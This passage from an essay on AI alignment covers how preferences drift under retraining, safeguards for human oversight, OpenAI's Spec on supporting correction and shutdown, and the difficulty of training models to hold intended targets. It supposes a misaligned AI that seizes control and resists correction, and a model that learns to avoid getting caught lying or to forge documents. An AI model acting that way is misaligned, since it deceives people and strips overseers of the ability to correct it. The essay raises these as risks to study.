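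Carroll and colleagues identify the same problem with retraining an AI on people's latest preferences. In their example, once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, asking him again only confirms that he wants more conspiracy theories.

One safeguard would be to pause each intervention from time to time and ask the person what she wants while she is free of its effects, as doctors withdraw a drug to see whether a patient still needs it. This would expose sedation, but it would work less well for electrical brain stimulation, because someone who craved the current might beg for it back. It also wouldn't restore wishes that had already shrunk.

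A revisable target therefore depends on people who are awake, know what is going on and still care about it. Protecting them has to be a condition on everything the AI does, rather than one more item in its score. OpenAI's October Spec asks for something close to this. Mowshowitz reports that it requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to flag any evidence that oversight has been compromised. But a misaligned AI that has taken control has probably already resisted correction, so it would need some other reason to let Marta correct it afterwards.

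### Getting a model to hold the target

Laukkonen and colleagues note that a developer can write down the right target and still train a model that pursues something else. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring training methods to help them internalise the Spec's principles.

Targets that are harder to counterfeit may also be harder to train into a model. A company can collect millions of thumbs-up ratings in a day, but it has to wait months to learn what people regret. If it used both in training, the model would probably learn mostly from the ratings.

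Training might instil honesty more firmly than concern for flourishing, because a rater can often check a reply for lies on the day the model writes it, but nobody can check that day how the reply will affect Marta's life. However, raters can penalise only the lies they catch, so a model might learn either not to lie or not to get caught. Both lessons would produce much the same behaviour until the AI could forge letters that nobody could check.
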